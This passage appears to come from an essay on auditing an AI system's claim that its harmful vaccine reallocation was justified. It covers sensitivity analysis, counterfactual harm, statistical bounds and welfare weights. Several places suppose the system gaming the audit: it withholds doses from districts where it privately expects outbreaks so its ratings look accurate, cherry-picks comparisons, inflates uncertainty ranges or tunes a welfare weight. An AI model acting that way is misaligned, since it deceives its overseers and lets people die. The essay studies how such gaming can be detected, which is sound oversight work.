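The auditor now only has to decide whether the risk in B was above 5%, not whether it was 10%, which is easier to argue about with imperfect evidence. If both claims might be partly right, then with w = 1 any combination where 200p + F = 10 breaks even, such as a 2.5% risk and 5 future lives.

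How far a premise can move before the verdict changes depends heavily on the values of the other premises. If F stays at 30 and w at 1.5, p would have to fall to −12% to change the verdict. Since a probability can't be negative, a system could report that its conclusion holds at any outbreak risk. That statement would be correct, but it would repeat the mistake of varying only one premise at a time.

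Governments use the same calculation to assess their own plans. *The Green Book (2026)*, which UK government departments must follow for significant public spending, requires officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and to include them when they present the results. A switching value can be the value at which the plan's net benefit would become negative, or the value at which another shortlisted option would become better. When nobody can price a benefit, officials can work out what it would have to be worth for the plan to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely.

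American agencies call the technique break-even analysis. Their guidance is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. The office issued a new edition in 2023, but *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), a White House executive order from January of that year, directed it to revoke that edition and reinstate the one from September 2003. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 edition, an agency that can't put a figure on some benefit asks how small the benefit could be before the rule's net benefit reached zero. Agencies have done this for counter-terrorism rules, where nobody knows how many attacks a rule will prevent. The auditor has a very similar problem with an outbreak that didn't happen.

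The British definition refers to the value of "a key variable", in the singular. The guidance suggests scenario analysis and simulation for riskier plans, but a department could calculate a switching value for each assumption separately, keeping its own optimistic figures for the others, and miss a redundant pair.

### Arguments that come without numbers

Many harm justifications will contain no formula. The system might write that B was in danger, that trust in vaccines matters for decades, and that the deaths in A were regrettable but justified. Computer scientists can analyze such cases with a quantitative argumentation framework, a diagram in which arguments support or attack one another and each has a starting score between 0 and 1. A fixed rule then computes the strength of the main claim from the scores and the links between arguments.

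One such rule, DF-QuAD, works in two steps. It combines the supporting arguments into a single strength, and does the same for the attacking ones:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

Then it adjusts the main claim's starting score using the gap between support and attack. If support is stronger, the score rises by the gap multiplied by the starting score's distance from 1. If attack is stronger, the score falls by the gap multiplied by the starting score.

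Suppose, with made-up scores, that the claim "the transfer was justified" starts at a neutral 0.5. The outbreak argument and the trust argument each support it at 0.8, and the deaths in A count against it at 0.7. The combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.63. Removing either supporting argument leaves it at 0.55, still above the neutral score, but removing both lowers it to 0.15. The redundancy problem therefore occurs with verbal arguments as well as with numbers, and testing sets of arguments together is still the remedy.

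*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to fill in the diagram. A model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it, and in a deeper version does the same for each of those arguments. The method uses a separate prompt to get a confidence score for each argument. DF-QuAD then combines the scores into a final strength for the claim, and the program labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

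The researchers tested this with seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, covering common misconceptions, puzzles that need several steps, and medical exam questions. The method was about as accurate as asking the model to reason step by step. With Mixtral, for instance, the best version got 81% of the misconception claims right, against 77% when the researchers simply asked whether each claim was true. In an extra test on the medical claims with GPT-4o, the best version got 83% right, against 85% for simply asking. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well write better arguments.

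The main advantage is that a person can dispute a specific step. In one example, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because it had given an attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to the correct one. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim. The shortcut for finding decisive sets requires this property, so an auditor can use the shortcut on these diagrams too.

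I would not hand the ruling to such a system, though, and neither should an auditor.

The scores are still a model's judgments. When each main claim started with a neutral score, so that only the arguments counted, GPT-3.5 got 56% or 57% of the multi-step puzzles right, barely better than chance. When the model also supplied its own starting confidence in the claim, accuracy rose to 70% with the shallow diagram. Much of the accuracy apparently came from that starting confidence, for which the diagram gives no reasons.

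The scoring prompt also asks for a single score covering both an argument's truth and its relevance, so a true but uninformative premise could score well. A system that can write arguments with little effort can get a high combined score by producing many weak ones. Ten arguments at 0.3 each combine to 0.97, which is higher than a single strong argument at 0.9.

### Which default value to use

All these measurements depend on the default values. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor sets the outbreak risk to 4% instead of 0. With F = 0 and w = 1.5, the total is now 1.5 × (2 + 8) − 12 = +3, so dropping the outbreak and trust claims no longer reverses the verdict. The auditor must also drop the weight, which brings the total to −2. The weight is now decisive, although the auditor has learned nothing new about it. The Shapley shares also change. The outbreak claim's share falls from 25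 lives to 15, and the weight's share rises from 13.5 to 15.5. At a default of 6%, the total stays positive whichever premises the auditor drops.

The main argument for counting unsupported benefits as zero is that the system should have to supply the evidence, because it chose to make the claim and usually has the best access to whatever evidence exists. The rule gives the system a reason to keep records, and the system gains nothing by inflating a figure it can't back up. Zero is also simple enough that two auditors will agree on it.

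But setting p to 0 is biased against the system, because it assumes that an outbreak in a poorly vaccinated district was impossible, which is surely false. An honest health officer who prevents outbreaks would fail nearly every audit run this way. Zero can also favour the system, for example if the auditor adds a term for lost trust in district A and sets it to zero for lack of evidence. Setting the welfare weight w to zero would mean that people in B don't count at all, so its default is 1.

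A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases, is a better estimate when one exists. The UK government does something like this to correct for optimism bias, planners' tendency to expect low costs and high benefits. It tells officials to lower their benefit estimates by an amount based on how far off past forecasts for similar projects were. If the system has a track record, an auditor could shrink its forecasts in the same way. But somebody must decide which cases are similar, and each side will prefer the comparison that helps it. There may also be no track record for fifty-year forecasts of trust, and there is certainly none for a welfare weight.

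The remaining option is to use ranges instead of single numbers. With p between 0 and 10%, F between 0 and 30 and w between 1 and 1.5, the net benefit lies anywhere from −10 to 66. This reflects the uncertainty but doesn't settle much. A further step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the ranges thousands of times. If one assumes that every value is equally likely, the transfer comes out as justified in about 95% of draws.

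That figure is close to worthless because the system supplied the top of each range and could raise the figure by exaggerating. Had it claimed 300 future lives instead of 30, the result would have been above 99%. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs, and in an audit that check has to come before the simulation. The draws are still useful for Monte Carlo filtering, in which the analyst compares the inputs of the successful draws with those of the failures. In every draw where the transfer fails, p is below 5% and F is below 10, while w can be anything from 1 to 1.5. This again points to p and F as the decisive pair.

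Zero seems to be the best default for finding out which claims need support, but a poor estimate of what is true. An auditor can start with zero, then repeat the tests with base rates where they are available. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a guide to auditing mathematical models, recommends making the choice of scenario an input to a single analysis, so that nobody can dilute the result across several separate ones. The choice of default can be an input too. In the vaccine case, the auditor would report that, with equal weights and no credit for future trust, the transfer fails if the outbreak risk is below 5% and passes if it is above.

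## Testing claims about what would otherwise have happened

With equal weights and no credit for future trust, the verdict depends on whether district B's outbreak risk without the doses was above 5%. Nobody can measure that risk in B, because B got its doses, but an auditor can still learn quite a lot about it, mostly from other districts.

### Only one of the two outcomes ever happens

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take any unit u, which could be a patient, a school pupil or a district. It has two potential outcomes: Yₜ(u) if it gets the treatment, and Y꜀(u) if it doesn't. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

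effect on u = Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Nobody can observe both what happened and what would otherwise have happened. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one. Holland admits that a light switch looks like an exception, since you can flick it and see the room both ways, but this assumes the room would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, you would be much less sure what the switch did.

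This is why a quiet year in B could mean either that the campaign prevented an outbreak or that none was coming. The campaign saved 200 people in the first case and nobody in the second. The system's claim of 20 lives (10% of 200) is a weighted average of the two, so it could not have been the actual number saved in B.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "scientific" solution is to assume that two units, or one unit at two times, are alike enough for one to stand in for the other. The "statistical" solution is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. He warns that both rest on assumptions nobody can test directly. All the tests below use one of these two solutions.

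### The harm is a counterfactual too

The outbreak in B and the 12 deaths in A both depend on claims about what would otherwise have happened. People in A certainly died, but the register doesn't show which 12 of them would have lived if the doses had stayed. An auditor who rejects the outbreak claim merely because nobody saw B without the campaign would also have to reject the figure of 12, because nobody saw A with its doses. An error in that figure would also change the switching value for the outbreak risk, which would fall from 5% to 3% if the true figure were 8.

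Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Let U be how well off the person is, and pick a default action to compare against, such as giving a placebo. Then:

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U as things turned out)

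The formula averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The "max" means that only losses count. The formula for benefit is the same, but with the two terms swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall change in expected welfare.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. In total, 80% survive.
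- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Again, 80% survive.

Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, and half of those would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1. The benefits are 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, so both treatments have a net gain of 0.3. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

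A "factual" definition of harm, based only on what happened, can't distinguish these treatments by their survival rates. You could fix this by adding a penalty for deaths after treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues prove that for any such factual objective, some change in the environment would make it favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains. The proof assumes that people care at least partly about outcomes, and not only about which action the system takes. It does not show that such a change is likely.

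In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, and her AI assistant can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance will never choose the trade, however strong the penalty. It would rather shrink or cancel the investment, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

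Auditors could not determine the exact harm of treatment 2 from even a perfect trial. The trial would show that 50% of patients survive without the treatment and 80% with it, which is compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, because the 20% who die on the treatment might all have died anyway or might all have lived. Richens and colleagues get exactly 0.1 because they assume a full causal model of the disease. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later critique with the same main title as their paper, emphasizes this problem and adds that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can produce cycles when outcomes have more than two levels.

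The vaccine formula uses only net totals, and averages are enough to calculate those. The 2 fewer routine deaths in B could mean that the vaccine saved two people, or that it saved five and killed three through reactions. The total is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the vaccine killed anyone, which would matter to the families of those who died.

The choice of default also needs scrutiny, because a system that can pick its own can make almost any action look good by comparing it with something terrible. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy rather than with doing nothing.

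### Held-out cases

The strongest test is a lottery. Suppose forty districts have the same risk rating and the agency has doses for only twenty. If it draws lots, travel, crowding and any unmeasured factors will differ between the two groups only by chance. The outbreak rate in the districts that lost the draw is a fair estimate of what the others would have faced without the doses.

The sample has to be big enough, though. If the risk really is 10% per district, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten held-out districts all stay quiet. That chance falls below 5% only with 29 or more districts.

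When there are too few doses for every district at risk, some will go without, and a lottery among equally rated districts changes only how the agency picks them. Holding doses back would be callous if there were enough for everyone. The bigger practical problem is that someone has to set up the lottery in advance. An auditor who arrives afterward can only look for accidental lotteries, such as a flooded road that stopped a delivery at the last minute.

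### Matched comparisons

The next best test is to compare outcomes in the treated district with those in similar districts. Both sides in the vaccine case already rely on this comparison for their figures of 12 and 2. But there is room for choice in which districts count as similar, and that choice can reverse the answer.

Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, show how bad this can get. Their subject is another harm that people defend by the deaths it prevents: in 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution might have saved about eight potential victims. No American state could use the death penalty in 1975, and by 1977 thirty-two states had legal death penalty statutes. In those states, homicides per 100,000 people went from 10.3 to 9.7. In the rest, they went from 8.0 to 6.9. There are three obvious ways to estimate the effect of the law:

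- Compare the death-penalty states before and after: 9.7 − 10.3 = −0.6, so the law saves lives.
- Compare the two groups in 1977: 9.7 − 6.9 = +2.8, so the law costs lives.
- Compare the changes in the two groups: −0.6 − (−1.1) = +0.5, so the law costs lives, but fewer.

The arithmetic is correct in all three estimates. Each is right if its assumption holds: that nothing else changed over the two years, that the two groups of states were alike to begin with, or that they would have followed the same trend. Manski and Pepper suggest that a reader might find none of these assumptions credible.

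An AI system or an auditor that chooses the comparison after seeing the results can run all three and report the one that best supports its case. Both sides should agree on the comparison districts and the method before anyone opens the death registers.

### Base rates and the 100 districts

A system can always reply that B was a special case and no other district is a fair match. One way to answer this is to compare B with other districts that the system also rated at 10%. B's rating should already reflect whatever the system knew about travel or missed vaccinations there.

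Suppose the auditor goes through the planning files and finds 100 comparable district-years (one district for one year) that the system also rated at 10% but left untreated. If the rating was right, about 10 of them should have had outbreaks, but only 3 did.

Could that be bad luck? If each district-year really had a 10% risk, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer outbreaks would be:

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) = 0.00003 + 0.0003 + 0.0016 + 0.0059 ≈ 0.008

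That is less than one in a hundred, low enough to refute the claimed risk by any ordinary standard. If the system now claims that B was riskier than the others, this implies that its rating missed something. It then has to state what other information it had about B and show that it had this information before the transfer.

It would be easy to stop here and declare the transfer unjustified, but that would be a mistake. Refuting 10% doesn't establish 3%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of risks that fit 3 outbreaks in 100 reasonably well, runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. With F = 0 and w = 1, the net benefit is:

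- at 0.6%: 2 + 1.2 − 12 = −8.8
- at 3%: 2 + 6 − 12 = −4
- at 8.5%: 2 + 17 − 12 = +7.0

The best estimate is that the transfer caused a net loss of four lives, but the data are also consistent with a net gain of seven. The switching value of 5% is well inside the interval. If the true risk were exactly 5%, the auditor would see 3 or fewer outbreaks about a quarter of the time.

More cases would narrow the interval. If the auditor found 500 such district-years and the rate stayed at 3%, the top of the interval would drop to about 4.9%, just under the switching value.

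These calculations treat the district-years as independent, but outbreaks are not. A virus that reaches one district may well reach its neighbour, so 100 district-years in one region could provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. This makes the true interval wider than the one above and somewhat weakens the case against the 10% figure. Spreading the sample over several regions and years would reduce the problem.

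### Bounds

An auditor who isn't willing to assume that B resembled the untreated districts can follow the economist Charles Manski, who starts with no such assumption, sees what range of answers the data allow, and then adds assumptions one at a time.

The death penalty data show the method. In 1977, 70% of Americans lived in states with the death penalty, where the homicide rate was 9.7. Nobody knows what the rate in the other states would have been with the death penalty, but Manski and Pepper assume that it must lie between 0 and 35, since no state in either year had a rate above 32.8. So if every state had the law, the national rate would be between:

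0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.8 and 0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × 35 = 17.3

The same reasoning gives 2.1 to 26.6 if no state had the law. Subtracting the extremes puts the law's effect between −19.8 and +15.2 homicides per 100,000. This range is very wide and will always include zero, however many states are in the data.

The range narrows to −9.6 to +15.2 if we assume the law's effect was the same in 1975 and 1977, and to −2.8 to +7.7 if we also assume there was no national trend in homicide. To tell whether the effect was positive or negative, we have to assume quite a lot about the trend, and different assumptions give opposite answers.

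Here is the same exercise for B, with F = 0 and w = 1:

| What the auditor assumes about B | Outbreak risk without the campaign | Net benefit in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | −10 to +190 |
| Its risk was between half and double that of the untreated districts | 0.3% to 17% | −9.4 to +24 |
| Its risk was the same as theirs | 0.6% to 8.5% | −8.8 to +7.0 |
| Its risk was the same as theirs, and the 3% is exact | 3% | −4 |

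Only the last row shows whether the effect is positive or negative, and its assumptions are too strong to believe. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off that Manski (2011) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*.

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting an exact answer that the evidence can't support. In 2010, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the American health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Its former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, made different assumptions and predicted a $562 billion increase, also with no range. Manski blames the incentives, and tells a story, which he says may be apocryphal, of an economist who offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast and was told to give a single number instead.

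The system's flat 10% is the same sort of number. Manski also describes how an analyst can defend an assumption that the data can't refute by saying "I will maintain this assumption until it is proved wrong". Auditors should expect to hear this argument, which isn't illogical but shifts the burden of proof onto everyone else.

Even with bounds, somebody still has to decide what to do. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes a common approach, judging each policy by its worst case, and notes that it can be overcautious or fail to recommend anything. The verdict can also depend on how outcomes are measured. In the third row of the table, the transfer's worst case is a loss of 8.8 lives compared with leaving the doses in A, so this approach rejects it. But if the auditor compares total deaths under each option, the same approach approves the transfer,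 because it leads to 12 deaths in A, while leaving the doses there could lead to up to 19 in B (2 routine deaths and 17 expected from an outbreak). The auditor should at least say which measure they used.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

The weakest test on this list starts with a comparison as stated and calculates how wrong it would have to be for the conclusion to fail. It collects no new evidence about B.

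The usual worry is a confounder, some unmeasured factor that affects both who gets the treatment and what happens to them. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use a study of infant feeding as their example. Babies who had only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who had only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for income, birth weight and several other things, but not for smoking. How much could smoking explain? The most that a confounder can distort a risk ratio is:

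bias factor = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

where a is how many times the confounder multiplies the risk of death, and b is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. If smoking made these deaths four times as likely and was twice as common among formula-feeding mothers, the factor would be 8 / 5 = 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of about 2.4, so smoking of that strength couldn't explain the result away.

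Since nobody knows a and b, VanderWeele and Ding set them equal and ask how large they would need to be to explain the whole association. They call the answer the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the feeding study, the E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) ≈ 7.26. To explain away the result, a confounder would have to be linked to both feeding and death by a factor of about seven, beyond everything the researchers had already adjusted for. At the lower end of the confidence interval, a ratio of 1.8, the E-value is 3.0. A reported link between breastfeeding and lower leukaemia risk is highly statistically significant but has an E-value of only 1.8.

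The same formula works on B. Suppose the system claims that the districts where it sends campaigns are riskier than the others in ways its ratings don't capture. To raise the risk from 3% to the claimed 10%, the hidden difference would have to account for a risk ratio of 3.33, which has an E-value of 6.1. Some factor would have to be about six times as common in the chosen districts and make outbreaks about six times as likely, which is a lot for a risk rating to miss.

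But raising the risk to 5% takes a ratio of only 1.67, which gives an E-value of 2.7. A busy border crossing or a crowded workers' hostel could plausibly cause confounding that strong. Like the confidence interval, the sensitivity analysis casts serious doubt on the 10% claim and leaves the sign of the result unsettled.

An E-value shows how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away a result, but not whether one exists. A rare confounder would distort the result less than the formula allows. People tend to use E-values to reassure themselves. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* mentions a literature search that found 516 E-values in 87 papers up to the end of 2018. Few of those papers concluded that confounding threatened their results.

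### When other cases can't stand in for this one

The auditor could not check the claim about B on its own, but could check it as one of a hundred similar claims. Auditors will often be able to do this with an AI system, because a system that manages vaccine stock makes the same sort of decision repeatedly and can log a probability each time. They would have much less evidence for checking the claim of a human official who makes one such decision in a career.

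Comparison with similar cases fails for unique events. If the system had claimed to prevent the first outbreak of an unknown virus, the auditor would have no archive of similar districts to search. The auditor could check every 10% warning the system has issued on any subject. That would test its general forecasting ability, which matters for the ruling, but would provide little evidence about this virus.

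The comparison also fails when the untreated cases differ from the treated ones, and this problem is worst when the system itself decides which cases go untreated. Manski describes a study he did with Daniel Nagin on whether confining young offenders in Utah in residential facilities led to more reoffending than treating them outside. Judges had chosen which offenders to confine, and nobody knew exactly how. If the judges had picked whichever sentence made reoffending least likely for each offender, the data suggested that confining everyone would lead to more reoffending than confining no one. If they had confined the offenders they thought were high-risk, the same data suggested the opposite.

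The vaccine system is in the judges' position. If it honestly sends doses to the districts it considers most at risk, the remaining districts will be safer than B was, so the 3% will understate the risk B faced. If it instead aims to look right, it could withhold doses from districts where it privately expects an outbreak. This would make its 10% ratings seem accurate, but people would die as a result. Or it could treat every district it rates at 10%, leaving the auditor with no untreated cases.

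The records don't show why the system chose as it did, so more statistical analysis of them won't fix this problem. Before any harm occurs, the agency has to take part of the choice away from the system by drawing lots among equally rated districts whenever doses run short.

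## Testing how much each person's welfare is made to count

Choosing districts by lottery can improve the estimate of p, but it can't show whether a life in B should count 1.5 times as much as a life in A. Unlike a forecast, a welfare weight is not a prediction, so no result can refute it. An auditor can still check where the system got the weight, whether it used the same weight in other decisions, and how much the verdict depends on it.

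The auditor should start by asking the system for its reason, because reasons usually contain facts. Suppose the system explains that the people it saves in B are young and would each have lost 30 years of life, while the people who died in A each lost 20, which gives a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. The auditor can check those ages in the death registers and the outbreak archive. If the people who died in A were just as young, this reason for the weight fails, although someone could still propose 1.5 on other grounds. If the ages are right, the only remaining question is one of value, namely whether to count years of life, which favours the young, or to count lives.

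### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

The British economist Lionel Robbins doubted that facts could ever settle whether one person is capable of more happiness than another. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) he recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain to a high-caste Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this answer, but he couldn't think of any observation that would refute it. People's choices show how each of them ranks the options, but not how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

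This doubt applies to the auditor as much as to the system. If no observation supports a weight of 1.5, none supports a weight of 1 either. Robbins was willing to treat people as equals, but he regarded that as an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. The auditor therefore needs a moral argument for using 1 as the default.

The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in two articles, in 1953 and 1955. Imagine someone who has to choose between two policies and has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the n people affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational chooser would pick the policy with the higher expected welfare:

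expected welfare = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Everyone's welfare has the same weight, 1/n, so nobody counts extra for living in B. A death in B could count 1.5 times as much only if the person who died lost 1.5 times as much welfare. Harsanyi also thought Robbins had made comparing people's welfare sound more mysterious than it is. People do it all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and he expected them to disagree much less if they knew more psychology.

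The philosopher John Rawls disagreed with Harsanyi. He thought that people who didn't know who they would be would protect the worst-off position instead of maximising the average. And someone who imagines being first the Brahmin and then the untouchable still needs a common scale for the two lives, which Robbins said nobody had. But Harsanyi's argument gives the auditor a decent reason to start from 1 and to expect an explanation from anyone who wants a different number.

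### The main weighting rules

Most weights that people seriously propose follow one of these rules, where u is a person's welfare and y is their income:

| Rule | Weight on B relative to A | When it gives 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | Never |
| Priority to the worse off | (u in A / u in B)^γ | With γ = 1, if people in B have two thirds of the welfare of people in A |
| Weights by income | (y in A / y in B)^η | With η = 1, if people in B have two thirds of the income of people in A |

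Under the priority rule, a gain counts more when the person who gets it is worse off, and the exponent γ sets how much more. At γ = 0 the rule gives everyone equal weight, and as γ grows the result depends more and more on the worst-off person alone. The rule needs a number for each person's welfare, so Robbins's doubt applies fully to it.

Income weights have a different rationale, that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that such weights would make a dollar's worth of impact represent the same welfare whatever the person's income. The strength of the weights depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary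 guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. That guidance covers discounting later benefits, but η is also the exponent in income weights. If people in B had half the income of people in A, those three values would give B weights of 2, 2.5 and 2.8 relative to A. A system could cite a respectable source for any of them, so the auditor needs a reason for the exponent too.

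Using income to justify the 1.5 has a more basic problem. Income weights convert money into welfare, but the vaccine formula counts lives. A poor person may benefit more from an extra dollar, but it doesn't follow that their death is a greater loss. To count a life in B for more because B is poor, the system needs the priority rule, and it should state that it is using it.

### What governments prescribe

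British and American guidance has recently moved in opposite directions. The UK government tells officials to estimate a proposal's social value, which includes people's wellbeing and the distribution of gains and losses as well as money. It defines social value as value to UK residents. Taken literally, this definition gives a benefit to someone abroad zero weight, so deciding whose welfare to include is also a way of deciding how much it counts.

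According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new Green Book more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where relevant. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for doing this and considers how benefits in one market can pass into another. For example, a better bus service in a poor area might push up rents, and landlords would then get part of the gain. Similarly, if the weight in B is based on the district's poverty, an auditor should check whether the people the campaign protected were the district's poor residents.

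*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how the 2023 edition of the United States' Circular A-4 let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income. The government removed this option when it returned to the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses.

All of these weights apply to money. British transport appraisal puts the same value on preventing a death whatever the person's income, so a system that weights lives by district can't claim to follow that practice.

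### How much of the verdict rests on the weight

With no credit for future trust, the weight at which the transfer breaks even is:

w = 12 / (2 + 200p)

| Outbreak risk in B | Lives saved in B | Weight needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3.2 | 3.75 |
| 3% | 8 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 12 | 1 |
| 8.5% | 19 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 22 | 0.55 |

At the 3% risk that the auditor measured in untreated districts, the transfer needs a weight of 12/8 = 1.5, exactly what the system claimed. This match looks suspicious, and the auditor should ask when the system chose that weight.

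The match doesn't prove, though, that the system chose the weight to get the answer it wanted. At the 10% risk it claimed, a weight of 0.55 would have been enough. It could have known that the real rate was closer to 3%, since the outbreak records were in its own files. But a system trying to strengthen its case would probably have chosen 2, because 1.5 only breaks even at that rate. People also choose round numbers like 1.5 for many other reasons. And the match depends on a small number of outbreaks. One more among the 100 district-years would have put the break-even weight at 1.2, and one fewer would have put it at 2.

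As with the 10% figure, the dates in the planning files are better evidence than the coincidence. If a file from two years earlier showed a weight of 1.5 applied to other districts, that would remove most of the suspicion.

### What earlier choices reveal

A system that makes many allocation decisions leaves evidence about the weights behind them. Suppose that a year earlier it could have saved 11 people in districts like B at the cost of 10 in districts like A, and refused. If it was counting weighted lives, the refusal implies:

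11w ≤ 10, so w ≤ 0.91

With a weight of 1.5, the 11 people would have counted as 16.5, and the system should have gone ahead. At 0.91 and a 3% outbreak risk, the calculation gives a loss of about 4.7 lives for the present transfer.

The system's refusals set an upper limit on the weight, and the transfers it carried out set a lower limit. If it had also given up 6 lives in A to save 7 in B, w would have to be at least 0.86, which leaves a narrow range. If it had given up 10 lives to save 8, w would have to be at least 1.25, and no single weight would fit both that choice and the refusal. Close calls are the most useful, because a transfer that gives up 10 lives to save 50 shows only that w is at least 0.2.

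The auditor has to use the numbers that the system predicted at the time, because the system based its choice on them. The system's inaction is evidence about w only if the system had considered the transfer.

The system may reply that it refused for some other reason. It might hold, for instance, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and many people would agree. But then the same principle applies to the 12 people in A. To square the refusal with a weight of 1.5, a death that the system causes has to count at least 1.65 times as much as one it fails to prevent. Applying that to the present case gives:

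1.5 × 8 − 1.65 × 12 = −7.8

So the excuse makes the system's position worse. An auditor should always carry an explanation for an old decision over to the new one.

Economists do the same with taxes, using what they call the inverse-optimum method. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2012), François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro took France's tax and benefit system as given and solved for the welfare weights that would make it the best available. This reverses the usual procedure, in which an economist starts with the weights and works out the best tax system.

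Suppose, for illustration, that giving poor households $1 through tax credits costs the government $1.10, because some of them then work less. Taking $1 from rich households raises only $0.65, because they also work less or find ways to avoid the tax. To give the poor $1, the government has to take 1.10/0.65 = $1.69 from the rich. It would redistribute more if it thought this exchange was worth making and less if it thought the cost was too high, so a government that is content with its current policy values $1 for the poor about as much as $1.69 for the rich. Nathaniel Hendren estimated these costs for the United States in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020) and concluded that a dollar to the poor should count roughly one and a half to two times as much as a dollar to the rich.

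The method's weakness is that it assumes the government understood the effects of its taxes. If a tax is so high that cutting it would raise more money, the method gives the people who pay it a negative weight, as if the government wanted to hurt them. A mistake or an old political deal is usually a better explanation. An AI system's decisions can also be mistakes, so one odd refusal is much weaker evidence than twenty that fit the same pattern.

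Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva loosened the framework in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016). They let the weight on a person depend on things other than their welfare, such as whether they earned their income by effort or by luck. A small reform is then an improvement if:

g₁ × (gain to person 1) + g₂ × (gain to person 2) + … > 0

where each g is a person's weight. This captures many ordinary ideas about fairness that a simple sum of welfare leaves out. The price is that weights chosen this freely may not add up to a consistent ranking of policies, as Itai Sher later showed. For an audit, the useful part is that the person proposing a weight has to name the features it depends on. If B gets 1.5 because its hospital closed, the auditor can look up every other district whose hospital closed and see whether the system gave them 1.5 as well.

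### Inferring weights from a model's answers

If a system has few past decisions to examine, an auditor could ask it a long list of hypothetical questions instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ:

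P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. The fit improved as models got larger, and the largest models had preference cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) in under 1% of sampled triples. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had coherent value systems.

GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny preferring either country if asked directly. The weight a system claims to give each person's welfare may therefore differ from the weight its choices imply. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) mentions other research that also found large differences between stated and revealed preferences.

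These exchange rates aren't welfare weights of the kind in the vaccine formula. To get them, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

On this logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds no more than going from 1 to 2. In the vaccine formula, each life in B adds the same amount, w, so no single w fits a model whose answers follow the curve.

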